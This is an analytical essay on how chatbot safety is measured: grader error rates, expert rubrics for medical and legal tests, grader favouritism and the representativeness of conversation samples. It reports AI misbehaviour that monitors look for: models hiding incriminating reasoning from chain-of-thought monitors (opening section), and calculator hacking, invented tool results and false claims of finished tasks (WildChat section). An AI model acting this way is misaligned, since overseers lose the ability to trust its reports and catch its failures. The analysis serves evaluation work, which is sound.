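Every rate in these studies is the share of responses that a grader flags, which may differ from the share that are really bad. If r is the true rate, a grader that catches a share s of the bad responses and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones will report

s × r + f × (1 − r)

Suppose 10 responses in 100,000 are dangerous, and the grader catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one good response in 2,000. It will report about 9 + 50 = 59 per 100,000, and most of its flags will be false. If a new model halves the true rate, the reported figure falls only to about 54.5. Checking the forecast after release won't reveal the problem, because the same grader makes the same mistakes on the real conversations, so the forecast can exactly match the rate measured after release even though both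 are wrong.

Preparing the data can also mislead a grader. OpenAI found an apparent rise in fabricated facts with GPT-5.5 and suspected that de-identification had caused some false positives. It didn't explain how, but a grader might think the model invented a detail if the filter had removed that detail from the prefix.

In the same card, OpenAI tested its grader for coding agents on 21 real transcripts that people had judged serious. Over repeated runs, the grader also rated them serious 97.6% of the time. OpenAI then removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the grader's instructions to simulate an unforeseen failure. The grader still gave 95% of the serious cases at least its second-highest observed level of severity, but it rated fewer than half of them as serious. Human reviewers mainly read the cases rated serious, so they could miss a new kind of failure even after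 the grader had flagged it.

Graders for deception usually need the chain of thought, because the final answer may not show whether a false statement was deliberate. This evidence is getting weaker. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. That could explain some of the fall in flags, although Astra also behaved better in other tests that judged actions directly. Transformer, an AI news site, quoted Tomek Korbak, a main contributor to the replay study, as saying that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

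Grading medical advice depends less on the chain of thought, because a dangerous dose is visible in the answer. But if a parent asks about ibuprofen, the grader has to know that the drug can harm diseased kidneys, notice that the parent mentioned kidney disease an hour earlier, and decide how much a warning makes up for a dangerous dose. Replaying more conversations doesn't show whether a doctor would agree with the grader.

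## Sector test sets written and graded by professionals

Doctors can write the rubric for the ibuprofen question in advance, so the grader only has to check each response against it. Writing a rubric for each conversation takes several experts' time, so test sets made this way tend to have hundreds of items, while a replay study can use hundreds of thousands.

### From a user's question to a graded item

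Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) document well how they built *LexRubric*, a Chinese legal test. They started with more than 50,000 real legal questions from members of the public, lawyers, companies and public institutions. They scored each question for difficulty, completeness, practical value, legal relevance and whether anyone could answer it. They chose 622, rewriting those that were valuable but unclear. Legal experts wrote another 250 in the style of China's judicial examination.

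For each question, experts wrote a reference answer and then a rubric. Each criterion had to cover a single point, and a grader had to be able to judge it with a yes or no from the response alone. Criteria were worth from −10 to 10 points, with negative values for things a response should avoid. The score is

(points for all the criteria the response meets) ÷ (sum of the positive points)

so a response can score at most 100%, but it can also fall below zero.

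Three experts worked on each item separately before the team merged their rubrics. Each expert received about $44–74 per item, and the total came to about $154,000. The team then tried the rubrics on three sizes of Qwen, Alibaba's model family. Alibaba employs two of the researchers. If a smaller model scored higher than a larger one, or the rubric barely separated them, an AI tool proposed repairs for the experts to approve. The team dropped items that still didn't separate the models. The final set has 649 items, and those from consultations have an average of 22 criteria each.

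Few legal tests start from what ordinary people ask. Chen and colleagues compared 13 and counted only their own as doing so, although *PLawBench* (2026), another Chinese test graded by rubric, also covers consultations with the public. Experts can also grade by comparing answers directly. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), they used both this method and rubrics to assess answers to the same legal tasks. For an education test set, teachers would also have to decide whether a good response to a homework question gives the answer at all.

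### A rubric for the ibuprofen question

Suppose a doctor drafts this rubric, which has 12 positive points:

| Criterion | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Warns that ibuprofen can harm this child's kidneys | +5 |
| Asks what the pink medicine was | +3 |
| Tells the parent to call the kidney clinic or an on-call doctor before giving ibuprofen | +2 |
| Lists signs that the child needs emergency care | +2 |
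| Names an ibuprofen dose without raising the kidneys or the earlier medicine | −8 |

One response asks what the pink medicine was, gives a dose based on age in case it wasn't ibuprofen, and lists the emergency signs. It never mentions the kidneys. A parent who followed it could injure the child, but the response still scores 3 + 2 = 5 points, or 42%, and avoids the penalty because it asked about the earlier medicine.

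A second doctor notices this and splits the penalty into two criteria. A response now loses 8 points for naming an ibuprofen dose without mentioning the kidneys, and 4 for naming one without asking about the earlier medicine. The same response scores 3 + 2 − 8 = −3 points, or −25%. A response that only states a dose gets −100%. A response gets 75% if it warns about the kidneys, sends the parent to the clinic and lists the emergency signs, but ignores the pink medicine.

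The doctors also had to judge how many points each criterion was worth. If they had set the penalty about kidneys at 4 points instead of 8, the dangerous response would have scored +1 overall. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 health test, because the people who weighted its criteria gave no transparent reason for ranking one above another. GAPS generates its rubrics from medical guidelines instead. Guidelines could support the warning about kidneys, but they are unlikely to cover an unidentified pink medicine.

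Even with an agreed rubric, doctors often disagree about whether a response meets it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors and found that they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Which doctor was grading explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, so differences in strictness between doctors were not the main reason. The criterion explained another 15.8%, and neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%.

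Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds that doctors would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Real users often leave things out, so doctors will probably disagree more about items from production logs than about more complete, clearly worded ones. In HealthBench, the model grader agreed with doctors about as often as they agreed with each other, 55–75% of the time. That is as much agreement as anyone could expect, but it doesn't establish who is right when doctors disagree.

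### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026 with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot for medical staff. The test has 525 conversations about clinicians' work, whereas the 2025 HealthBench had 5,000 about health more generally. The tasks are consultations about care, writing and documentation, and medical research. The tested model writes the next response in each conversation, and GPT-5.4 grades it against a rubric that doctors wrote for that conversation.

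The title of OpenAI's paper calls the conversations "real clinician chats". Doctors wrote them in exchanges with a chatbot, but they are not production logs of ordinary use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third came from red teaming, in which doctors looked for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI also over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

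These were the scores at launch:

| Who answered | Score |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Doctors | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The result is impressive because the doctors had unlimited time and access to the web, but their writing style may have lowered their scores. For *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, medical experts answered in 94 words on average, while models typically used 200–500. Shorter answers meet fewer criteria. When OpenAI published the earlier HealthBench, it acknowledged that doctors don't usually answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

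OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) offers some evidence that doesn't depend on counting criteria. A panel of doctors reviewed 3,500 responses, comparing answers by other doctors with answers by models. They rated answers by GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, above the other doctors' answers on every quality they assessed. However, writing a good chat response is only a small part of a doctor's job.

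Newer models do better. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) ran the test on 22 models and broke the results down by medical specialty and type of work. An average must lie between its lowest and highest parts, so GPT-6 Astra's overall score is between 61.4 and 74.0, and Claude Opus 5.5's is between 58.4 and 67.0. Both ran without a clinical product around them, so they had less help than the version of GPT-5.4 that scored 59.0.

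For the ten best models in *InclusionMed*, the median score was 69.1 on communicating with patients, but only 49.9 in paediatrics and 47.0 on medical calculations. A question about a child's dose involves both weak areas. These figures are imprecise because the test contains at most 64 paediatric cases and 34 calculations. The questions also came from clinicians, and a parent would probably give the model less information.

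### Why a score on hard cases is not a failure rate

A rubric score is an average share of points, so it is a poor measure of how often a model gives a dangerous answer. A model that gets 60% on each of ten questions averages 60%, as does a model that gets 75% on nine and −75% on the tenth. The first model's answers may all be incomplete but harmless, while the second model's tenth answer could put a child in hospital.

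Even if an evaluator counts failures directly, the measured failure rate depends on the share of hard questions in the test. Suppose a chatbot fails on 40% of hard questions and 4% of others. Hard questions make up 10% of the conversations that doctors collected, but the evaluator raises their share to 35% of the test. Among ordinary users, only 1% of questions are hard.

| Conversations | Share that are hard | Failure rate |
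| --- | --- | --- |
| Test | 35% | 0.35 × 40% + 0.65 × 4% = 16.6% |
| Collected by doctors | 10% | 0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 4% = 7.6% |
| Ordinary use | 1% | 0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 4% ≈ 4.4% |

The chatbot is the same in every row. An evaluator who knows the factor of 3.5 can calculate the 7.6% figure from the 16.6% figure, but needs data on actual use to get 4.4%.

The test also distorts the size of improvements. If a new version halves the failures on hard questions and changes nothing else, the failure rate falls from 16.6% to 9.6% on the test, a drop of 42%. In ordinary use, the rate falls only from about 4.4% to 4.2%, which most users would never notice. The new version may still be well worth having, because mistakes on hard questions can do the most damage.

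Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations during their everyday work and, according to The Decoder, rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. Yet it scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional. Both results can be true because everyday questions are easier and a safe answer can still miss many of a rubric's points. Neither figure measures the failure rate for patients at home. OpenAI monitors that use separately and reported in June that the share of health responses flagged for a possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months. It didn't give the starting rate, so the fall could have been from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%.

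Choosing test items that one company's model fails also makes comparisons between companies unfair. Suppose models A and B each fail on 10% of ordinary conversations, and an evaluator builds a test from A's failures. When the evaluator runs both models on the test, A might fail on only 80% of the items, because its answers vary a little from run to run, while B fails on 40%. B then appears to fail half as often as A, although the two are equally reliable in ordinary use. If doctors did most of their red teaming on OpenAI's models, this effect would have put those models at a disadvantage on HealthBench Professional.

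Evaluators may also remove items on which models all perform alike. LexRubric did this using Qwen models, and *InclusionMed* left out all of the 2025 HealthBench because eight models' scores were too close together. This is reasonable for a ranking, since such items don't help distinguish the models, but a regulator would badly want to keep a question on which every model gave a parent the same dangerous dose.

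### CompanionBench: real conversations behind a rewritten test

*CompanionBench* (August 2026) tests chatbots that people use for emotional support. Liu, Chai and colleagues built it from tens of thousands of real conversations. It has 500 pairs of items, each with a Chinese and an English version. Of these pairs, 417 derive from a single real conversation each, and a model invented the other 83 to fill gaps. The original conversations stay private. The release version contains a user profile, an event and an opening message, all rewritten by a model and reviewed by people.

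The team wanted to prevent anyone from identifying a real user, either from direct identifiers or from a combination of quasi-identifiers, while keeping the emotional tone and the psychology of the conversation. It lists eight kinds of change:

| Detail | What the team does with it |
| --- | --- |
| Names | Replaces them with roles, such as "the user's mother" |
| Places | Substitutes a different place of a similar kind |
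| Dates | Makes them relative, such as "three days ago" |
| Phone numbers, email addresses and accounts | Deletes them |
| Employers, schools, ID numbers and identifying combinations of details | Deletes them |
| The name of the app's AI character | Deletes it |
| Exact age | Replaces it with an age band |
| Records of users under 18 | Drops the whole record |

Applied to the parent's log, CompanionBench's rules on ages and identifying combinations could remove the child's exact age and any mention of the kidney disease, which a doctor needs to grade the answer. An emotional conversation can still be a fair test without such details, but the method would need changes before anyone used it for medicine.

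Reviewers read all 1,000 released versions and found no remaining personal information, but the team doesn't claim to have measured how much its process misses. Human review is a weak guarantee, because AI agents have identified scientists in interviews that Anthropic had already redacted. Rewriting at least prevents people from searching for the user's exact words, and the substituted places would mislead a stranger, though perhaps not someone who knows the user. It is also unclear whether the users agreed to have their conversations used this way. The paper's ethics statement refers to the data provider's terms, which license the conversations for training models.

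In the test, a model trained on real users' messages plays a user for 20 turns and reveals more only when the chatbot earns that user's trust. In one example, a woman who is getting married next year admits that she is terrified of marriage. She closes up if the chatbot tells her how happy the couple will be, but talks about her fear of losing control of her life if the chatbot recognises it. None of the 28 chatbots tested reliably reached the deepest level of disclosure. Their most common failing was sounding warm without giving real support, and the three built for role-play ranked near the bottom.

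The team left out acute crises, including suicidal ones, for ethical reasons. This protects the people whose conversations would have been the most painful to expose, but a high score is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot would handle the conversations in which it could do the most harm. A counsellor reviewed sensitive scenarios, but models scored all the responses, and according to the paper, nobody has yet checked their scores against experts' judgments.

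### Conv-to-Bench and what rewriting removes

*Conv-to-Bench* (dos Santos, Castro and colleagues, 2026) automates nearly the whole process for programming. The researchers grouped two million conversations from two public datasets, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, by topic, found 56,680 that were probably about code, and sampled 1,000. A model classified 545 of these as programming conversations. It then merged each user's requests into one instruction and discarded instructions that were too vague or depended on missing files. That left 387 instructions, which the model turned into 2,851 yes-or-no requirements. Only 256 of the requirements came from users' reactions to an answer, such as a complaint that the code didn't run.

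Programming experts checked a sample of 488 grades for each model grader. The main grader's agreement with them was 0.705, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the best case, Conv-to-Bench ranked models in the same order as BigCodeBench, an established coding test that took 20 people a year to build. This makes Conv-to-Bench a substitute that takes less work to build, but if the rankings are identical, the evaluator learned nothing new from the real conversations about which model is better.

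Merging the messages may be part of the reason. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and gave models the pieces over several turns. Average performance fell from 90% to 65%, because models that made a mistake early rarely recovered. Those models are old now, but Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) write in *Found in Conversation* that even frontier models still have this weakness. A test that gives a model one complete instruction can't detect this weakness.

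Conv-to-Bench would turn the parent's conversation into something like this: "My four-year-old has a rare kidney disease, has a fever and took an unknown pink medicine at six. How much ibuprofen is safe?" As with a simulated parent who mentions everything at once, the model no longer has to connect facts from different messages.

Tidying a single message can have a similar effect. An editor who finds "the pink medicine" unclear might change it to "children's ibuprofen", and the model would then have no reason to ask what it was. In *InclusionMed*'s results for HealthBench Professional, the ten best models did worst on criteria about gathering and clarifying information. Their median pass rate on these criteria was 66.1%, and this was the lowest category for seven of them. Filling in what users left out therefore removes some of the hardest parts of the test.

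Doctors agree more when a conversation has the necessary context, which is a good reason to rewrite conversations that lack it. Evaluators could get much of that benefit by leaving the parent's wording alone and giving only the doctors a note with the missing facts, such as what the pink medicine turned out to be. They could also run both versions of a sample of items and report the difference in scores, to show how much the rewriting helped the models.

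### Graders who share the developer's views

OpenAI works with more than 260 doctors in 60 countries. OpenAI says their feedback informs how ChatGPT answers health questions and also becomes the rubrics for evaluating those answers. A high score therefore partly shows that the model has learned these doctors' preferences, though it is reasonable to train a model towards what doctors consider good and then test for it. If these doctors like a chatbot to ask one question before giving advice, and another company's doctors prefer it to send the user straight to a clinic, each company's model will tend to do better on its own test.

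The scoring rules can favour a developer's style too. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for response length, since longer responses can otherwise earn points by covering more. In *InclusionMed*'s figures without this adjustment, Claude Opus 5.5 passed more of the criteria than GPT-6 Astra on medical accuracy (77.4% against 75.6%) and completeness (84.2% against 73.9%). With the adjustment, Astra scored higher in every specialty. The two sets of figures also combine the criteria differently, so length may not explain the whole reversal. Penalising length is defensible, since a worried parent, for example, needs a short answer. But OpenAI chose the size of the penalty, and that choice may have affected which company's model came first.

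A model grader may also favour answers from models in its own family. Liu and colleagues used graders from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that the graders favoured models from their own companies by about 0.2–0.3 points on a ten-point scale. That is larger than the 0.06-point gap separating the top three models in English.

Excluding graders from the tested model's own company creates a new problem when some graders are stricter than others. Suppose two models both deserve 8, and one of three graders always marks a point too low. With all three graders, each model averages 7.67. If the strict grader belongs to the first model's company and the evaluator leaves it out, that model rises to 8 while its equal stays at 7.67. Liu and colleagues therefore kept every grade and fitted a simple model,

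score = quality of the chatbot + leniency of the grader + random error

which estimates how lenient each grader is and removes the difference. This dilutes the favouritism without eliminating it. It also can't correct a view that all the graders share, such as a liking for confident answers.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is the only grader for HealthBench Professional, and OpenAI's models lead in most of its categories. PhysicianBench instead uses programs to check some of the changes that a model makes to patients' records, and there GPT-6 Astra passed 46 of 100 cases while Claude Fable 5.1 passed 62. The difference doesn't prove favouritism, because working with records takes different skills from answering a clinician's question. A more direct test would be to grade the same answers again with other companies' models, and to have doctors with no ties to OpenAI write new rubrics for a sample of the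 525 cases. If the models' order changed, the original ranking would have depended on who did the grading.

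## Representativeness: whose conversations are in the sample

The measured failure rate depends on which conversations are graded, even if every grader agrees on what counts as a dangerous answer. The *target population* is everything a claim is about, such as all the health questions people ask ChatGPT in a year. The *sampling frame* is the collection the evaluator draws from, such as the logs of users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. *Coverage error* arises when the frame leaves out part of the target population and the chatbot performs differently on that part.

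If the frame omits a share m of the population, and the failure rate is r_in inside the frame and r_out outside it, then

true rate = (1 − m) × r_in + m × r_out

and an estimate based on the frame is off by m × (r_in − r_out). Suppose the frame omits 20% of health conversations. The chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 30 of every 100,000 conversations inside the frame and 90 of every 100,000 outside it. The true rate is 42 per 100,000, so the estimate is too low by 12. A sample ten times as large from the same frame would only estimate the wrong number, 30, more precisely.

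### Representative of what?

Whether a sample is representative depends on the claim it is meant to support. If a regulator asks how often ChatGPT gives dangerous answers, the target population is all its responses, and heavy users should count for more because they receive more of them. If the regulator asks how many patients get dangerous advice, each patient should count once. These two ways of counting can give very different results. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), just over 5% of ChatGPT messages concern healthcare, but one in four regular users asks about it in a given week. A random sample of messages will therefore seldom include someone who asks a single question about a lump, and will include many messages from a programmer who sends fifty a day.

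A claim about all patients may also cover people who have never used a chatbot. A hospital that plans to offer a chatbot to every kidney patient can't assume that those patients will ask what today's users ask.

For a claim about the riskiest conversations, the target population is the small group of conversations in which a mistake could seriously hurt someone. A random sample of all conversations contains very few of these, so an evaluator would do better to find as many of them as possible and sample at random from those.

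### What OpenAI's replay sample leaves out

Williams and colleagues excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex and users who had opted out of model improvement from their replay study. Because of technical limits, they also excluded every conversation with a file attached. They acknowledge that their rates best describe the remaining traffic. A sector set built from the same sample would have the same gaps.

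Losing people who opt out or use a temporary chat could bias the results in either direction. They may be hiding something sensitive, such as an addiction or a criminal charge, so losing them would tend to remove difficult questions from health and legal samples and make the chatbot look safer. But people who find the privacy settings may also be experienced users who explain their problems well, and losing them would make the chatbot look worse.

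Leaving out business customers changes the kinds of questions in the sample. A health sample excludes hospital staff who use their employer's account, though this matters little if the claim is about parents at home. A legal sample still includes tenants asking about their deposits but excludes many lawyers checking contracts. Lawyers are more likely than tenants to notice a wrong answer, but their clients may lose more money if they miss one. OpenAI's usage statistics have the same gap, and the company's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that they understate use at work and in education. Leaving out the API also excludes conversations in health apps and legal research tools that other companies build on OpenAI's models, with their own instructions and safeguards.

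Excluding conversations with attachments probably harms representativeness the most. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot. In 12.8% of those about symptoms and health concerns, users asked for a plain explanation of laboratory or imaging results. Many people with such a question would upload the report. If the parent had photographed the bottle of pink medicine instead of describing it, their conversation would not have been in OpenAI's sample. Legal questions often start from a lease or a letter from a court, so a sample without attachments would miss many cases in which the model misreads a clause.

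Some health conversations may be missing for another reason. OpenAI launched a separate Health space in January 2026 and promised not to train its foundation models on conversations there. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) says ChatGPT would suggest that users move health conversations into it. Williams and colleagues sampled GPT-5.4's traffic in March. They don't mention the Health space, but a sample limited to chats available for improving models would presumably omit it. The gap was probably small then, because OpenAI first offered the space to a small group of users.

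The rule has since changed. Under OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, OpenAI may use conversations that refer to connected medical records to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. If these conversations enter the next sample, the measured failure rate for health could change even if the model and its users stay the same.

Outsiders don't know what share of health conversations these exclusions remove, but they can calculate how different the missing conversations would have to be to change the results. If 20% are missing, the failure rate among them would have to be six times the measured rate to double the overall figure (0.8 + 0.2 × 6 = 2). If half are missing, three times would be enough. A sixfold difference would be surprising if the conversations are missing because people changed a setting, but less so if they are missing because they depend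 on reading a scan or a contract. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty without exposing anyone's messages by publishing the share of health and legal conversations that each exclusion removes.

### WildChat as a substitute for production logs

Outsiders who want to replay conversations usually have to use a public dataset such as WildChat, whose users differ a great deal from typical chatbot users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* compared WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. The table shows the average share of a user's conversations on each of four subjects. "Occasional" users were active on 1–10 days and "frequent" users on 26 or more.

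| Subject | Copilot, occasional users | Copilot, frequent users | WildChat, occasional users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Even WildChat's occasional users behaved more like Copilot's frequent users, probably because WildChat recruited through a website for people interested in AI models. WildChat's later data also contain huge bursts of identically worded prompts, apparently sent by programs, so the researchers excluded everything from September 2024 onwards.

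These bursts could distort the results of other studies. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) examined 37,845 Australian conversations from a version of WildChat that runs to July 2025. They classified most of them as work-related, and translation was the most common specific task. By contrast, *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that about 73% of ChatGPT messages worldwide were probably unrelated to work by July 2025. Translation was also one of the tasks in the automated bursts, so some of the Australian "users" may have been programs, although Australians may also use ChatGPT differently.

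In June 2026, Sheahan and Carroll tested whether WildChat could predict how models behave in production despite these problems, using a version that ends before the bursts. They replayed about 100,000 randomly chosen conversations with each of five OpenAI models: o3 and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 Thinking graded the final responses for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers then compared the rate of each kind with estimates from at least about 200,000 production conversations per model.

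Ninety-five percent of the predictions fell within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rate. The errors were 1.86 times as large as those from replaying each model on its own users' conversations. WildChat conversations also elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the production rate. This is a good result for old conversations from unusual users, and it gives outsiders a rough idea of which failures are common and which are rare.

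But a factor of 11 is a wide margin. A prediction of 10 failures per 100,000 responses is compatible with an actual rate anywhere from about 1 to 110. The changes between OpenAI's releases were often smaller than a factor of two, so WildChat is much less useful for telling whether a new model is an improvement. In their July paper, Williams and colleagues found that WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

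Predictions from WildChat were much less accurate for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as inventing tool results or claiming to have finished a task. Errors in those categories were on average about 37 times as large as in the others. A few very large misses must account for most of that difference, because the six categories and five models give about 30 of the 95 predictions, and only about five of the 95 can have missed by more than a factor of 11. WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work. About 67% of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

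The July paper reports a smaller average error for WildChat than the June study did, a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replaying recent production conversations. Its figures can't directly replace the earlier ones because it covers only GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the June study also included o3 and GPT-5. For the misalignment categories alone, WildChat's average error was a factor of 3.6 with five models and 2.5 with three. These figures rose to 4.0 and 3.1 when the grader had no access to the chain of thought, which outsiders usually lack.

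Only OpenAI could run this check, because it requires the real failure rates from OpenAI's logs. An outsider who replays WildChat with Claude or Gemini doesn't know how far the estimated failure rates are from the real ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that the errors might be larger for other companies' models, since WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT.

Sheahan and Carroll used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also appeared in a ranking made with Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two methods ordered 53 of the 55 pairs the same way. Agreement between two tests is weaker evidence than agreement with production, and Sheahan and Carroll note that both tests may simply reflect a model's general quality.

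None of the 19 categories covers wrong medical or legal advice, so the study does not show how well WildChat would predict advice to take dangerous doses. OpenAI could extend the comparison to those failures and publish the prediction errors, which would help outsiders without releasing any conversations.

### What a clean result shows about one sector

When an evaluator grades n random conversations and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. At that rate, a sample of n conversations would have a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. For a sample of 100,000, this 95% upper bound is 0.003%. But if only 5% of the sample, or 5,000 conversations, is about health, the bound for health is 3/5,000, or 0.06%, which is twenty times higher. OpenAI says ChatGPT receives billions of healthcare messages a week. A failure rate of 0.06% would mean 600,000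 dangerous answers for every billion of those messages, and the evaluator couldn't rule out that rate even after finding no failures in the sample.

The bound is even weaker for a question like the parent's. In Costa-Gomes and colleagues' data, nearly one in five health conversations concerned personal symptoms or conditions, and about one in seven of those were about someone else, such as a child or an ageing parent. That is about 3% of health conversations, close to the share about dependants in the chat histories that Indian users donated to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella. Applying that figure to ChatGPT gives only a rough guess, but it shows the scale of the problem.

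| Conversations | Number in a random sample of 100,000 | Upper bound if none fails | Total sample needed for a bound of 0.003% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100,000 | 0.003% | 100,000 |
| Health | 5,000 | 0.06% | 2 million |
| Someone else's symptoms or condition | About 143 | 2.1% | About 70 million |

These bounds assume that the conversations are independent and that the grader catches every failure. If the 5,000 health conversations came from 1,000 people who each asked much the same thing five times, they would provide little more information than 1,000 conversations, and the bound would be closer to 0.3%. If the grader caught only half the failures, the bound would double.

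Even large public datasets contain few usable conversations per specialty. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, started with about two million conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They removed conversations that were toxic or not in English, then those that weren't about health or were academic or fictional, which left about 37,000. Stricter filtering and removing duplicates reduced these to 11,000. That averages about 520 for each of their 21 medical specialties, so finding no failures in a specialty of that size would put an upper bound of about 0.6% on its failure rate.

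Each filter also narrows the population. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), 478,498 of WildChat's 1,039,785 conversations are in English, so an English-only study discards more than half of them before selecting those about health. A toxicity filter may also remove frank questions about sex, drugs or self-harm, where bad advice can do great damage.

### Sampling more where it matters

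The oversampling that Williams and colleagues suggest for rare failures is a form of *stratified sampling*, which means dividing the population into groups, called strata, and choosing how many conversations to draw from each. The evaluator then uses *reweighting* to give each group its real share in the overall estimate:

overall rate = sum over groups of (group's share of the population × failure rate in the group)

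Suppose an evaluator can grade 5,000 health conversations, and 2% of all health conversations are about children's medicines. A random sample would contain about 100 conversations on that topic, but the evaluator draws 2,000 of them instead.

| Group | Real share | Graded | Failures | Failure rate | Contribution to overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Children's medicines | 2% | 2,000 | 40 | 2% | 0.04% |
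| Other medicines | 18% | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.09% |
| Other health questions | 80% | 2,000 | 1 | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Total | 100% | 5,000 | 46 | | 0.17% |

Dividing 46 by 5,000 gives 0.92%, more than five times the correct estimate of 0.17%, because the sample heavily overrepresents risky questions. With the correct weights, the overall estimate is about as precise as one from a random sample of 5,000. The estimate for children's medicines is about four and a half times as precise as it would be from that random sample, because it comes from twenty times as many conversations.

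The weakness is in the largest group, where one more failure would raise the overall estimate from 0.17% to 0.21%. One more failure among the conversations about children's medicines would raise it by only 0.001 percentage points. So if the classifier that sorts the conversations often puts dangerous questions about children into the largest group, a handful of them will make the overall estimate vary widely.

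*Adopt ≠ Adapt* reweighted the sample it used to check its own classifier, which judged whether a chatbot had completed the user's task. Two people agreed with the classifier's labels on only 52% and 39% of the original stratified sample. Reweighting the sample to match how often the classifier used each label raised the estimated agreement to 72% and 81%. The lower figures are still useful because they show that the classifier may be unreliable on less common cases.

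Evaluators can also reweight a dataset they didn't design. To make WildChat's mix of subjects resemble that of occasional Copilot users, an evaluator could give each programming conversation about a third of its normal weight and each travel conversation about five times. This assumes that WildChat's few travel questions are similar to the ones those Copilot users ask, and any unusual questions would also get about five times their normal weight.

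An evaluator also can't reweight by a characteristic that nobody recorded. WildChat includes country and language, but its users are anonymous, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* notes that their demographic make-up is therefore unclear. If older people who take several medicines are scarce in WildChat, an evaluator can't identify their conversations to give them more weight. And if a sample contains no conversations with attachments, reweighting can't add them.

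### Changes in who asks and what they ask

An evaluator needs current figures on use to choose the weights. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) gives monthly figures up to September 2026 for the topics of messages on individual plans, with breakdowns by age and by typically masculine or feminine first names. It includes little about business use, and the age figures cover only users who stated their age. But anyone can download the data, so an outsider could use it to correct the mix of topics in a public dataset.

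Language and country matter a great deal for sector sets. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, led by Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. In Costa-Gomes and colleagues' sample, about 45% of conversations were in English and 22% came from the United States. A test limited to American users would miss most people who ask about their health. The gap could be worse for law, because the right answer about a lease depends on where the property is. Ma and colleagues found that Australians who mentioned their country often brought up its laws, regulators and public services.

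The mix of conversations in a sample also depends on the device and the time of day. On computers, Copilot's health users did more academic work and medical paperwork, while on phones they asked more about their own health. Questions about symptoms and emotional problems rose in the evening and at night. A sample taken from computers during office hours would therefore contain too few conversations like the parent's. This change in the kind of question is better evidence of a special need at night than the figure OpenAI stresses, that seven in ten health conversations in the US take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. Those hours cover only nine of the day's 24, so if questions were spread evenly around the clock, 62.5% would fall outside them, or 73% if clinics also close at weekends.

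The mix of conversations also changes over time. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the share of messages that involve making, analysing or finding images and other media rose to 7.8% after OpenAI released a new image tool in April. It exceeded 10% in Brazil and Colombia. A sample that excludes attachments may therefore represent less of ChatGPT's use than it did a year ago. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from people over 35 rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year. If older users ask about more illnesses and more combinations of medicines, the failure rate on health questions could rise even if the model hasn't changed.

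*Adopt ≠ Adapt* attributes most of the drift in Copilot use to new users. Between April and September 2024, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations, and requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users changed much less, but people who joined later had different habits from the start. A group of volunteers who donate their chats for years would therefore become steadily less representative, even if none dropped out, unless researchers kept recruiting newcomers.

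When the researchers counted the kinds of task in each part of a Copilot user's history separately, the number fell by roughly 10–30% over time. OpenAI's figures show that users had tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up, but this is a running total, which cannot fall, so it doesn't contradict the Copilot result.

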